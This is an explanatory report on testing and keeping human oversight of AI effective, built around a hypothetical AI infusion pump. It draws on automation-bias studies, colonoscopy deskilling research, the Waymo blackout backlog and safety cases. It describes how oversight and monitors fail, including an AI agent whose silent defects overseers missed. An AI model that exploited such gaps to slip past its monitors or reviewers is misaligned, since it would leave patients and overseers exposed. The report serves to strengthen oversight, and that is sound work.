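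How often the AI makes errors during a test affects the result. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained at least one false finding by the AI. This design collects many errors from few people and compares each reader's results with and without AI. But a radiologist who sees false findings in half the scans may soon distrust the software, which wouldn't happen if it were nearly always right.

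People are also more likely to miss rare errors. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when these appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in one image in a hundred. A test in which errors are more common than in real use can therefore make oversight look much better than it is.

The maker can't reproduce the pump's true fault rate, because each nurse would have to take part for years. The next best option is to give each nurse at most one fault. In a hypothetical plan, the maker runs 89 four-hour night sessions, each with a different nurse, in a simulated ward with three patients. In 59 sessions, a fault occurs at a random time after the first hour. The other 30 have no fault. Neither the nurse nor the staff in the room know which kind of session it is. In the briefing, the maker tells nurses that the pump can fail,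 as normal training would, but doesn't tell them that the session is a test of faults.

Because of the long quiet periods, the 89 sessions take 356 hours, whereas a test that triggered each fault after ten minutes might take 30 hours. But nurses are alert just after a briefing, so the shorter test would measure only how they respond when alert. The 30 sessions without a fault are also useful because they show how often nurses turn off an AI that is working properly.

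For each session, the testers record:

- whether the nurse noticed the fault, and how long after it began
- how long the nurse then took to set a suitable dose
- what the nurse checked before acting
- every override of a correct AI action
- how confident the nurse was that the pump was working

Confidence is worth recording mainly to compare it with what happened. It can't replace the first two measurements.

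### Telling good judgement from caution

A high detection rate doesn't prove good judgement, since a nurse who rejected every dose would catch every wrong one. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied to the oversight of AI, separates the ability to tell right from wrong outputs (sensitivity) from the general tendency to accept or reject them (bias). It uses two rates from the trial, the share of wrong outputs that people reject (H) and the share of correct outputs that they reject (F).

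sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people can't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. A positive c means they lean towards accepting outputs, and a negative c means they lean towards rejecting them.

Suppose the maker tests the pump's approval prompt for large dose increases in three versions, with these invented results:

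| Version | Wrong doses rejected (H) | Correct doses rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Original screen, with a warning that the AI makes mistakes | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Screen that also shows urine output | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

For the original screen, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53.

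The warning and the urine reading both raise detection from 60% to 80%, so a test that measured only detection would rate them equal. But the warning leaves d′ almost unchanged, which means that nurses reject more doses, both right and wrong, without getting much better at telling them apart. The urine reading gives nurses information that helps them distinguish wrong doses from right ones.

The difference matters more when errors are rare. If one prompt in 20 is for a wrong increase, 2,000 prompts contain 100 wrong doses and 1,900 correct ones. With the original screen, nurses catch 60 wrong doses and reject 190 correct ones. With the warning, they catch 80 wrong doses but reject 475 correct ones, so about 14 more patients wait for a drug they need for each extra wrong dose caught. With the urine reading, nurses also catch 80 wrong doses but reject only 95 correct ones.

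Whether the warning is worth having depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a wrong dose. Signal detection can't determine that, and its formulas assume that people's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. The formulas are good enough for comparing versions of a screen, but the maker should use the two rates directly for the pass/fail decision.

### What 40 clinicians did with 200 knee scans

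In an experiment on automation bias, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The researchers randomised which round came first and left 14 days between the two. Beforehand, they showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely.

With the AI's help, clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Those who weren't sports medicine specialists improved most, from 79.0% to 95.5%. But of the 290 mistakes that clinicians made with the AI, 132 (45.5%) were on scans that they had read correctly without it and that the AI misdiagnosed. The researchers attributed these mistakes to automation bias.

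Splitting the published results by whether the AI was right gives a clearer view of the effect:

| | AI right (91% of readings) | AI wrong (9% of readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians correct without the AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians correct with the AI | 99% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, clinicians did worse with its advice than they did alone, though they still gave the right answer two times in three. Because the AI was usually right, clinicians using it did better overall than either clinicians alone (87%) or the AI alone (91%). In interviews with 20 of the clinicians, none believed that the AI had misled them. A maker therefore can't detect automation bias by asking users about it.

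The 45.5% figure probably overstates the AI's influence somewhat. On scans that both the AI and the unaided clinician got wrong, the clinician switched to the right answer 38% of the time in the AI round, against the AI's advice. Clinicians evidently change their minds on difficult scans anyway, so some of the 132 mistakes would have happened without the AI.

If the 9% of cases the AI gets wrong include the most dangerous ones, an overall gain of nine points may not justify the risk. The pump's maker should therefore report the results for seeded errors separately, as in the table's right-hand column.

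Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Gaube and colleagues treat outperforming both as the most demanding goal of oversight, beyond taking over after a failure and detecting errors.

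The nurse overseeing the pump doesn't have to meet that goal on every dose, because the nurse is there for rare failures, which barely affect an average over ordinary cases. But the meta-analysis is a good reason to count wrong overrides, because a nurse who often overrides a controller that is usually right can make treatment worse.

### People overseeing AI agents

Recent experiments with AI agents were less encouraging than the knee scans. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, an error with no visible symptom. Some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

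The experiment measured three things that people often confuse: how well participants thought they were overseeing the agent, how much they checked, and whether the checking worked. A hospital that counts how often nurses open the pump's history screen would measure only how much they check.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports a more mixed result from three real X-ray experiments, in which a person worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents. The person caught 12% of the sub-agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These shares don't include errors that nobody noticed, so the true figures may be lower. Excluding self-corrections, the person caught about as many errors as the lead agent in two experiments and far fewer in the other.

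The person and the agents also tended to catch different errors. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. The agents also corrected the person, for example when the person said the team had collected no data but the files showed that it had. A reviewer who catches few errors can still be valuable if nobody else would have caught them. For the pump, the maker should count how many errors the nurses catch that the monitor misses.

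These studies cover software and laboratory work, so their percentages don't transfer to a hospital. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how software developers oversee agents, notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their real jobs.

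### Whether oversight gives false security

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI for long periods wears down the attention and judgement that oversight needs. Agents produce more material than anyone can follow, and users who are repeatedly asked for approval stop reading what they approve. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* goes further, arguing that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. It cites the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, run at Volvo, in which almost 30% of people crashed despite reminders to keep watching and explicit instructions about the car's limits.

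The critics are right that a person's presence proves very little. But the clinicians rejected two-thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses, so it would be wrong to conclude that human oversight never works. The experiments differ in several ways that may explain the results:

| Experiment | Result | Evidence that didn't come from the AI | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | Correct on 67% of the AI's errors | The scan and the patient's history | Give a diagnosis for every case |
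| X-ray team | Caught 12% to 26% of the sub-agents' recorded errors | Knowledge of what was physically plausible | Help to steer the work |
| Coding agent | Missed silent defects | Available only if they devised the right test | Judge the agent's work |
| Volvo car | 21 of 76 crashed | A clear view of the road | Watch, and act only at the end |

Independent evidence seems necessary, since people can't catch an error they have no means of seeing. The Volvo drivers show that it isn't enough, because they could see the object. The clinicians had to reach their own conclusion about each scan, whereas the drivers had nothing to decide until it was almost too late. The clinicians had also seen the AI make mistakes, while the car had been highly reliable until the end.

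This is an inference from four very different tasks, and none of these experiments varied the features one at a time, but the maker can do that for its own product. The features also take up the nurse's time, so for most doses the pump has to rely on its automatic limits. The nurse should judge only the few decisions for which the pump can provide separate evidence and enough time.

By this standard, relying on the nurse to notice bleeding gives false security unless the pump shows urine output or another separate measurement. Even then, the maker would have to include cases of bleeding in its tests to find out whether nurses catch them.

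### Which remedies help

Designers have proposed many ways to reduce automation bias but have tested few of them well. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 overview of reviews, found that the reviews mostly presented remedies as recommendations and did not synthesize evidence on whether they work.

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is disappointing. The release *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes a randomised study in which doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. A standard AI model made them more accurate, and a systematically biased one made them less accurate. Explanations that highlighted parts of an image didn't prevent this loss of accuracy. More than 450 clinicians took part, according to MDedge's *Systemic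 Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, so a very small sample doesn't account for the result. Even when an explanation shows what the model used, a clinician may not be able to tell that it was the wrong thing to use. Other kinds of explanation might do better. The pump's message "Pressure has not responded to the last three increases", for example, at least gives the nurse a fact to check.

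The knee experiment displayed the AI's confidence next to each diagnosis, colour-coded to make it easy to read, but clinicians still made the 132 mistakes. The display may have prevented other mistakes, but we can't tell because the experiment had no group that saw diagnoses without confidence levels.

A stronger measure is to withhold the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers found a middle range of AI outputs in which clinicians did better alone, and estimated that hiding the advice in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this figure by recombining answers clinicians had already given, without anyone using the altered system. Another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding advice helps when the person is better than the AI, but showing all of it is better when the AI is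 more accurate than the person. The equivalent for the pump is to ask the nurse to take over when the controller is unreliable, which makes sense only if the nurse can do better at that moment.

Requiring **an independent judgement first** has better support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants liked the designs less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the size of the effect on a hospital ward is unknown.

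Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at important points, rotating overseers and training people to recognise their own fatigue. These ideas are sensible and rest on research into attention, but a maker shouldn't count them as safeguards without a trial. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a visible failure could prompt people to look more closely, but the effect didn't always last, so visible errors aren't a dependable remedy either.

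The best-supported remedy is practical to use in the pump. Before displaying a proposed large increase, the pump could show the pressure, the past hour's doses and the urine output, and ask the nurse to choose between raising the dose, keeping it and examining the patient. It would then show the AI's proposal. This adds little work at two such prompts a shift, but the delay could do harm in an emergency, so the pump should skip the question when the pressure is falling fast. The maker can compare this version with the ordinary prompt, using the same seeded errors, and keep it only if nurses reject more wrong doses without also rejecting many more correct ones.

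## Keeping manual fallback usable in service

The hospital has to check the manual fallback regularly, because problems with it stay hidden while the AI is working. A trial with 59 nurses shows only what those nurses could do in the month of the trial. Two years later, some have left, others haven't set a norepinephrine dose by hand for months, and someone may have borrowed the reserve pump.

### Five things that have to work on the day

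| What the fallback needs | How it can fail unnoticed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People with current skill | The nurses on duty last set a dose by hand a year ago | Time each nurse in a drill every three months |
| Information that doesn't come through the AI | The bedside screen gets its pressure reading from the pump | In a simulation, switch off the controller and list the readings that remain |
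| Working manual equipment | The reserve pump has a flat battery | Run it on battery for 30 minutes every week |
| A written procedure | The chart describes an earlier version of the screen | Have a temporary nurse follow it without help |
| Enough staff | One nurse can take over one pump but not three | In a simulation, make all of a nurse's pumps fail at once |

Each check requires someone to carry out part of the task. Filing training certificates would be cheaper, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), an economic model of liability for AI oversight, describes procedure as "a poor proxy" for the ability to override. The model assumes, without testing it, that this ability decays "precisely when the system is good". The most direct evidence of this decay comes from colonoscopy.

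### What happened to colonoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres installed such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only the examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

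The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change.

The study can't show that the AI caused the drop, because the patients and the workload changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have looked for less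 time.

In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, also below the 28.4% they had achieved alone. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI was partly making up for a loss of skill, but a change in the patients could equally have lowered both rates.

Later studies found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its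 starting rate.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that adenoma detection without AI did not decline over three years at a Japanese centre. Henry and East (2026) interpreted the same data less favourably in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They noted that the doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and suggested that the software may have distracted them with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and the two groups of patients may have differed. The team also considers the studies of skill loss too varied for firm conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

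The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any effect may fade once people stop using AI. That wouldn't help a hospital whose pump fails while its nurses still rely on it every day. The Polish study is closer to that situation, although its evidence is weaker.

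Lack of practice probably does not explain the Polish drop, because the doctors still did almost half of their later examinations without AI. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspects overreliance. If overreliance is the cause, nurses need to practise judging the patient's condition for themselves as well as setting doses.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

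Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. US airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand more often when conditions allow. The danger was clear in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled an aircraft they could still have flown, and all 228 people on board died.

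In a 2014 study, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

A nurse will probably remember how to set a dose on an ordinary pump. The ability to judge which dose a patient needs, or to notice a false pressure reading, may fade sooner. A drill that tells the nurse what has failed and which dose to set would therefore leave out the skills most at risk.

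### Drills with the AI switched off

Some drills should be announced, with a nurse dosing a stable patient by hand for an hour while a colleague stays nearby. This keeps the skill in use at little risk. Unannounced drills show how the ward responds to a surprise, but they must use a simulated patient, because cutting off a real patient's AI to see whether a nurse notices would put that patient at risk.

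Mail & Guardian suggests a harder exercise, in which the AI keeps running but the organisers tell staff they can no longer rely on its recommendations. With the pump, this would test whether nurses stop using a displayed dose that still looks plausible.

No study establishes how often nurses need to practise. The Polish drop appeared within about three months, so one drill per nurse every three months is a reasonable start. The hospital could test some nurses after one month and others after six, and then adjust the interval. Each unannounced drill should record the same response times as the earlier trial with nurses, and also:

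- whether the nurse recognised which readings had become unreliable
- how long the simulated patient's pressure stayed in range over the next hour
- whether the chart, the reserve pump and a second nurse were where the procedure says

A nurse who takes more than the 450 seconds allowed in the pump's validation criterion should retrain before overseeing the pump again. The ward also needs a limit on how many nurses can fail before it withdraws the AI. Suppose it has 30 nurses and 95% of them can still meet the criterion. Five or more would then fail in the same round of drills less than 2% of the time. If the share has fallen to 80%, five or more would fail about 75% of the time. Five failures in a round is therefore a sensible limit.

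Withdrawing the AI at once would leave patients with nurses who have just shown they can't dose manually. The ward should instead put no new patients on the AI, bring in staff who can dose manually, and move current patients to manual dosing one at a time. Nurses then retrain by dosing manually under supervision.

### Hospital downtime procedures

Hospitals already have procedures for when their electronic records are unavailable. Staff typically consult a recent read-only copy, write new orders on paper forms, and telephone or carry test results to the ward. A named person declares when the downtime starts and ends. Afterwards, staff enter the paper records into the system.

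A copy that is an hour old is good enough for a list of allergies but could be dangerously wrong for norepinephrine. The pump's motor unit should therefore have its own small display of the current flow. A downtime procedure for the pump might then be:

1. The nurse calls for help and reads the current flow from the motor unit.
2. The nurse writes it on a paper chart with the time, the drug's concentration and the patient's pressure.
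3. The nurse sets the dose by hand and records dose and pressure every five minutes until the pressure is steady.
4. The nurse in charge checks whether other pumps have the same fault and moves staff to them.
5. Before the AI restarts, a second person checks that the pump has a record of everything given by hand.

The procedure also has to work for longer than a shift. After a ransomware attack in May 2024, staff at the American hospital chain Ascension worked on paper for weeks. A ward that can manage ten manual pumps for an hour by calling in everyone nearby may not be able to do so for a week.

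### How many people the fallback needs

Remote assistance for robotaxis shows how quickly a staffing plan can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one assistant covers 20 vehicles, each of which asks for help every two hours, and that each answer takes three minutes:

load = 20 × 3 ÷ 120 = 0.5

The assistant is busy half the time. Because requests arrive at random, some vehicles have to wait while the assistant helps another. If the length of the answers also varies widely, the usual queueing formula gives an average wait of 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) × 3, or three minutes. If ten assistants answer 200 vehicles from a single queue, they are just as busy, but the average wait falls to about one second.

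Then one event multiplies the requests tenfold. The lone assistant receives 100 requests an hour and can answer 20. Half the fleet of 20 vehicles would be stuck within about 12 minutes. The queue would level off at about 16 vehicles, rather than growing without limit as in the simple calculation, because the assistant frees 20 vehicles an hour and each drives for about 12 minutes before it needs help again, which keeps only four moving on average.

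The ten assistants would do no better if the event affected all 200 vehicles. They would also have less warning, because almost no vehicle waits on ordinary days.

Keeping up with the surge would take five assistants for every 20 vehicles, and restoring the usual margin would take ten. Companies are unlikely to keep that many people idle, so they also have to reduce the number of requests. They can give the vehicles enough information to decide more cases without help, or take them off the road before the queue builds up. They should also answer the most urgent requests first. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular vehicles before the rest could move.

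The pump has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a faulty update stops the AI on all three of a night nurse's pumps, three takeovers of 260 seconds each take 780 seconds. That is within the 900-second safe state but far over the 450-second limit. If the nurse has to work out the cause only once, the second and third pumps take about 100 seconds each and the total is 460 seconds, still slightly too long. Either the hospital needs a second nurse within reach, or the maker should never update all the pumps on a ward at once.

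### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the confirmation requests created a backlog, and some vehicles blocked junctions while they waited.

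Waymo (2026) reported most of these times in a filing to a California regulator. The mayor's texts come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first traffic lights out of action |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling vehicles because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
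| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive texts that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated there during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops and that over 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

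The effect on emergency services was still serious. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline, so the surge had overwhelmed the telephone line as well as the remote assistants.

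Philip Koopman, the vehicle-safety specialist who analysed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation largely supports him, since the company says it designed the confirmation checks for its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. The checks were a sensible precaution when a few vehicles occasionally requested confirmation, but they stopped traffic when hundreds of vehicles were in a blackout.

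Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles request help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies for that figure in February 2026, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of them disclosed it. Without it, nobody outside a company can calculate whether its fleet has enough assistants.

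Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that vehicles there send fewer requests. Both address the cause of the December backlog. They may help less after an earthquake, when fallen wires or damaged roads could make more requests necessary. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. The engineer Missy Cummings wants regulators to require backup remote operations.

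California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave a closed emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Remote staff must meet new standards for qualifications and training. Digital Policy Alert reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Another traffic breakdown occurred three days later, and KQED reports that a city supervisor has filed a letter of inquiry about it.

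The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency workers, not requests from the vehicles. The DMV's announcement mentions no minimum number of assistants and no test of how a company handles a surge in requests. A company could therefore meet the limit while its vehicles waited in junctions for help.

### Reducing the AI's authority and restoring it

Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after the requests surged, whereas half of the vehicles in the invented fleet would have been stuck after 12 minutes. An organisation can act faster if it has decided beforehand under what conditions it will reduce the AI's authority, and by how much.

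Fallback can switch off only part of a system. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported a DMV order that followed what Waymo called "encounters" with freeway construction zones. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five US areas where it had done so. Mail & Guardian proposes similar steps for AI in control rooms. As confidence in the AI falls, it would first lose its power to act, then be limited to advising, and finally only show operators the data without interpretation.

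For the pump, with invented limits, the steps might be:

| What the AI may do | When the ward moves to this level |
|---|---|
| Change the dose alone within the monitor's limits | Normal use |
| Make small changes alone and ask approval for larger ones | Seven or more holds in a week across ten pumps, or a fall of five percentage points in time within the target range over a month |
| Suggest a dose every 15 minutes for the nurse to set | The hospital changes to a sensor, or admits a kind of patient, that the maker hasn't tested |
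| Nothing | A dangerous dose gets past the monitor |

The weekly limit of seven holds comes from the earlier test results. With the alarm threshold at 15 mmHg, each pump has about nine false fallbacks a year and one real fault every two years, so ten pumps have about 1.8 holds a week. If these occur at random, a week with seven or more will happen by chance about once in seven years. If the true rate triples, the rule will detect the change after about three weeks on average, and the monitor will still protect each patient in the meantime.

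Counting holds won't reveal a controller that has started to give plausible but wrong doses, because the monitor lets those through. The hospital should also have a specialist review a random sample of patients each month and compare their doses with other signs, such as urine output. Overrides are harder to interpret, because a drop could mean that the AI has improved or that nurses have stopped checking it.

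Some reasons for reducing the AI's authority have nothing to do with the AI itself. For example, if a shift has too few nurses who have passed a recent drill, the nurse in charge should limit the number of patients on AI pumps before the shift starts.

Restoring authority should take longer than removing it. Mail & Guardian warns that repairing a failed data feed shouldn't automatically give the AI its old permissions back. After a dangerous dose, the pump could return in stages:

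1. The maker finds the cause, corrects it and repeats the validation tests that the correction affects.
2. For four weeks, the AI proposes doses on ten pumps without acting on them, and nurses dose by hand. The monitor records every hold it would have ordered, and the AI passes if there are no more than 12.
3. For another four weeks, the AI makes small changes for stable patients and asks approval for larger ones.
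4. A named senior doctor reviews the records and decides whether to restore full authority.

The AI has about a 96% chance of passing stage 2 if the rate of holds is normal, and about a 2% chance if the rate is still three times normal. Stage 3 is necessary because in stage 2 the nurses' doses keep correcting the patient's pressure, so small errors by the AI cannot build up.

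## Building the case for approval and keeping it valid

Somebody outside the company has to decide from the test reports whether the pump is safe enough to sell. To support that decision, the pump's maker uses the reports in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use.

FDA proposed safety cases for hospital infusion pumps in 2010. The first ones were poor, according to Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010), but FDA kept the idea in its final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which is still current. The guidance divides a safety case into claims about the product, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence is enough to support the claims. It covers conventional pumps. A pump whose AI sets the dose may need a stricter approval route,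 but the same structure suits it.

### The pump's argument

The top claim might be: "The pump is acceptably safe for adults in intensive care who need norepinephrine, on wards that have a trained nurse within reach and can dose by hand." Every condition in that sentence limits what the maker has to prove and where it may sell the pump. Four sub-claims support it, here with invented results:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | Answer |
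|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous faults in time | It caught all 299 seeded faults | Real faults may be of kinds that nobody put on the list | People outside the project added a third of the list, and the first wards use tighter dose limits |
| The held dose is safe for 900 seconds | The pressure stayed in range in all 299 simulated patients | Real patients may respond differently | Records of manual dosing show how real patients fared when nobody changed their dose for 15 minutes |
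| A nurse can override the AI in time at night | All 59 nurses took over within 450 seconds | Months of false alarms may slow nurses down | The ward times every nurse every three months |
| The ward can carry on without the AI | On three wards, the usual night staff dosed simulated patients by hand for a whole shift | Other hospitals may have fewer staff or reserve pumps | Each hospital repeats the exercise before the maker activates the AI |

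These answers are all incomplete. The records of manual dosing, for example, come mostly from patients nurses considered stable, so they are weak evidence about a patient who is deteriorating when the sensor fails. An assessor can accept a partial answer if the maker states what remains unknown and restricts the pump's use accordingly.

The second sub-claim excludes patients who are bleeding, so the maker needs a fifth sub-claim for them. This is the weakest part of the case because, even in the trial that best supports it, nurses accepted 20% of the wrong doses when the approval prompt showed urine output. Unless the maker can show that nurses who dose by hand miss bleeding at least as often, the top claim should exclude patients at high risk of it, such as those who have just had major surgery.

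FDA also recommends a "confidence case", a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. Its guidance gives starting examples, including a kinked tube, a stuck key and warnings so frequent that users ignore them. None of the examples describes a learned controller that orders the wrong dose while every part works, so the maker has to add that hazard itself.

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, which can lead them to overlook dangers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The pump's maker should therefore pay someone outside the project to fill in the column of doubts.

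### Tracing one hazard

An assessor will probably pick a few hazards and follow each one through the file. The points in the last column refer to Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which lists what the technical documentation must contain.

| Step | Entry for the pump | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The pressure sensor fails at night and the patient gets the wrong dose | Risk management file (point 5) |
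| Requirement | The pump holds the last verified dose until a nurse takes over | Design specification (point 2) |
| Criterion | 95% confidence that at least 95% of nurses take over within 450 seconds | Justification of the metrics (point 4) |
| Test result | 59 of 59 nurses succeeded, the slowest in 412 seconds | Signed test report (point 2) |
| Condition of use | A nurse trained within the last three months is within reach | Instructions for use |
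| Check in service | The hospital reports any drill that takes longer than 450 seconds | Monitoring plan (point 9) |

The FDA recommends this kind of tracing to show that every hazardous situation has at least one control and that the maker has verified and validated each control in the final design. If engineers changed the alarm sound after the trial, the 59 successes came from an earlier design and don't validate the final one.

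### Three gaps to look for

The pump's risk estimate assumes that nurses catch nine out of ten faults that the monitor misses, but the takeover trial didn't test this because the monitor worked and the alarm sounded. If nurses caught none of those faults, the estimate would rise from 0.0005 to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 harmful events per pump per year. With 1,000 pumps, that means five a year instead of one every two years. The maker needs another trial in which the monitor stays silent and the nurse has only the separate bedside alarm.

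**Testing only expert staff can hide failures among other staff.** Suppose 99.5% of regular intensive-care nurses can take over in time but only 70% of temporary nurses can, and temporary nurses make up a fifth of the rota. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 93.6%, which is below the limit. A trial with 59 regular nurses would still have a 74% chance of passing (0.995^59), compared with 2% for a trial with 59 nurses drawn at random from the whole rota.

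A maker that leaves the manual fallback to the customer should watch several ordinary wards try it. Article 14 of the AI Act lets makers leave oversight measures to customers only if the measures are "appropriate to be implemented" by them, and a measure that an ordinary ward can't carry out hardly meets that description. For example, a hospital with ten AI pumps and one reserve pump can't follow the instruction "the hospital must ensure that manual dosing is available" if a faulty update stops all ten.

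### What assessors examine in the EU

The AI Act requires technical documentation and instructions for use rather than a safety case, as set out in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. The documentation must include a description of the design and training data, an assessment of the human oversight measures, an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The maker of a medical device combines all this with its medical device documents in a single file, which it must keep for ten years after the product goes on the market.

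A file could contain everything on the list without explaining why 59 nurses are enough or how the ward would manage without the AI. Annex IV has no entry for manual fallback. The safety case explains both points, and the maker can submit it as part of the file.

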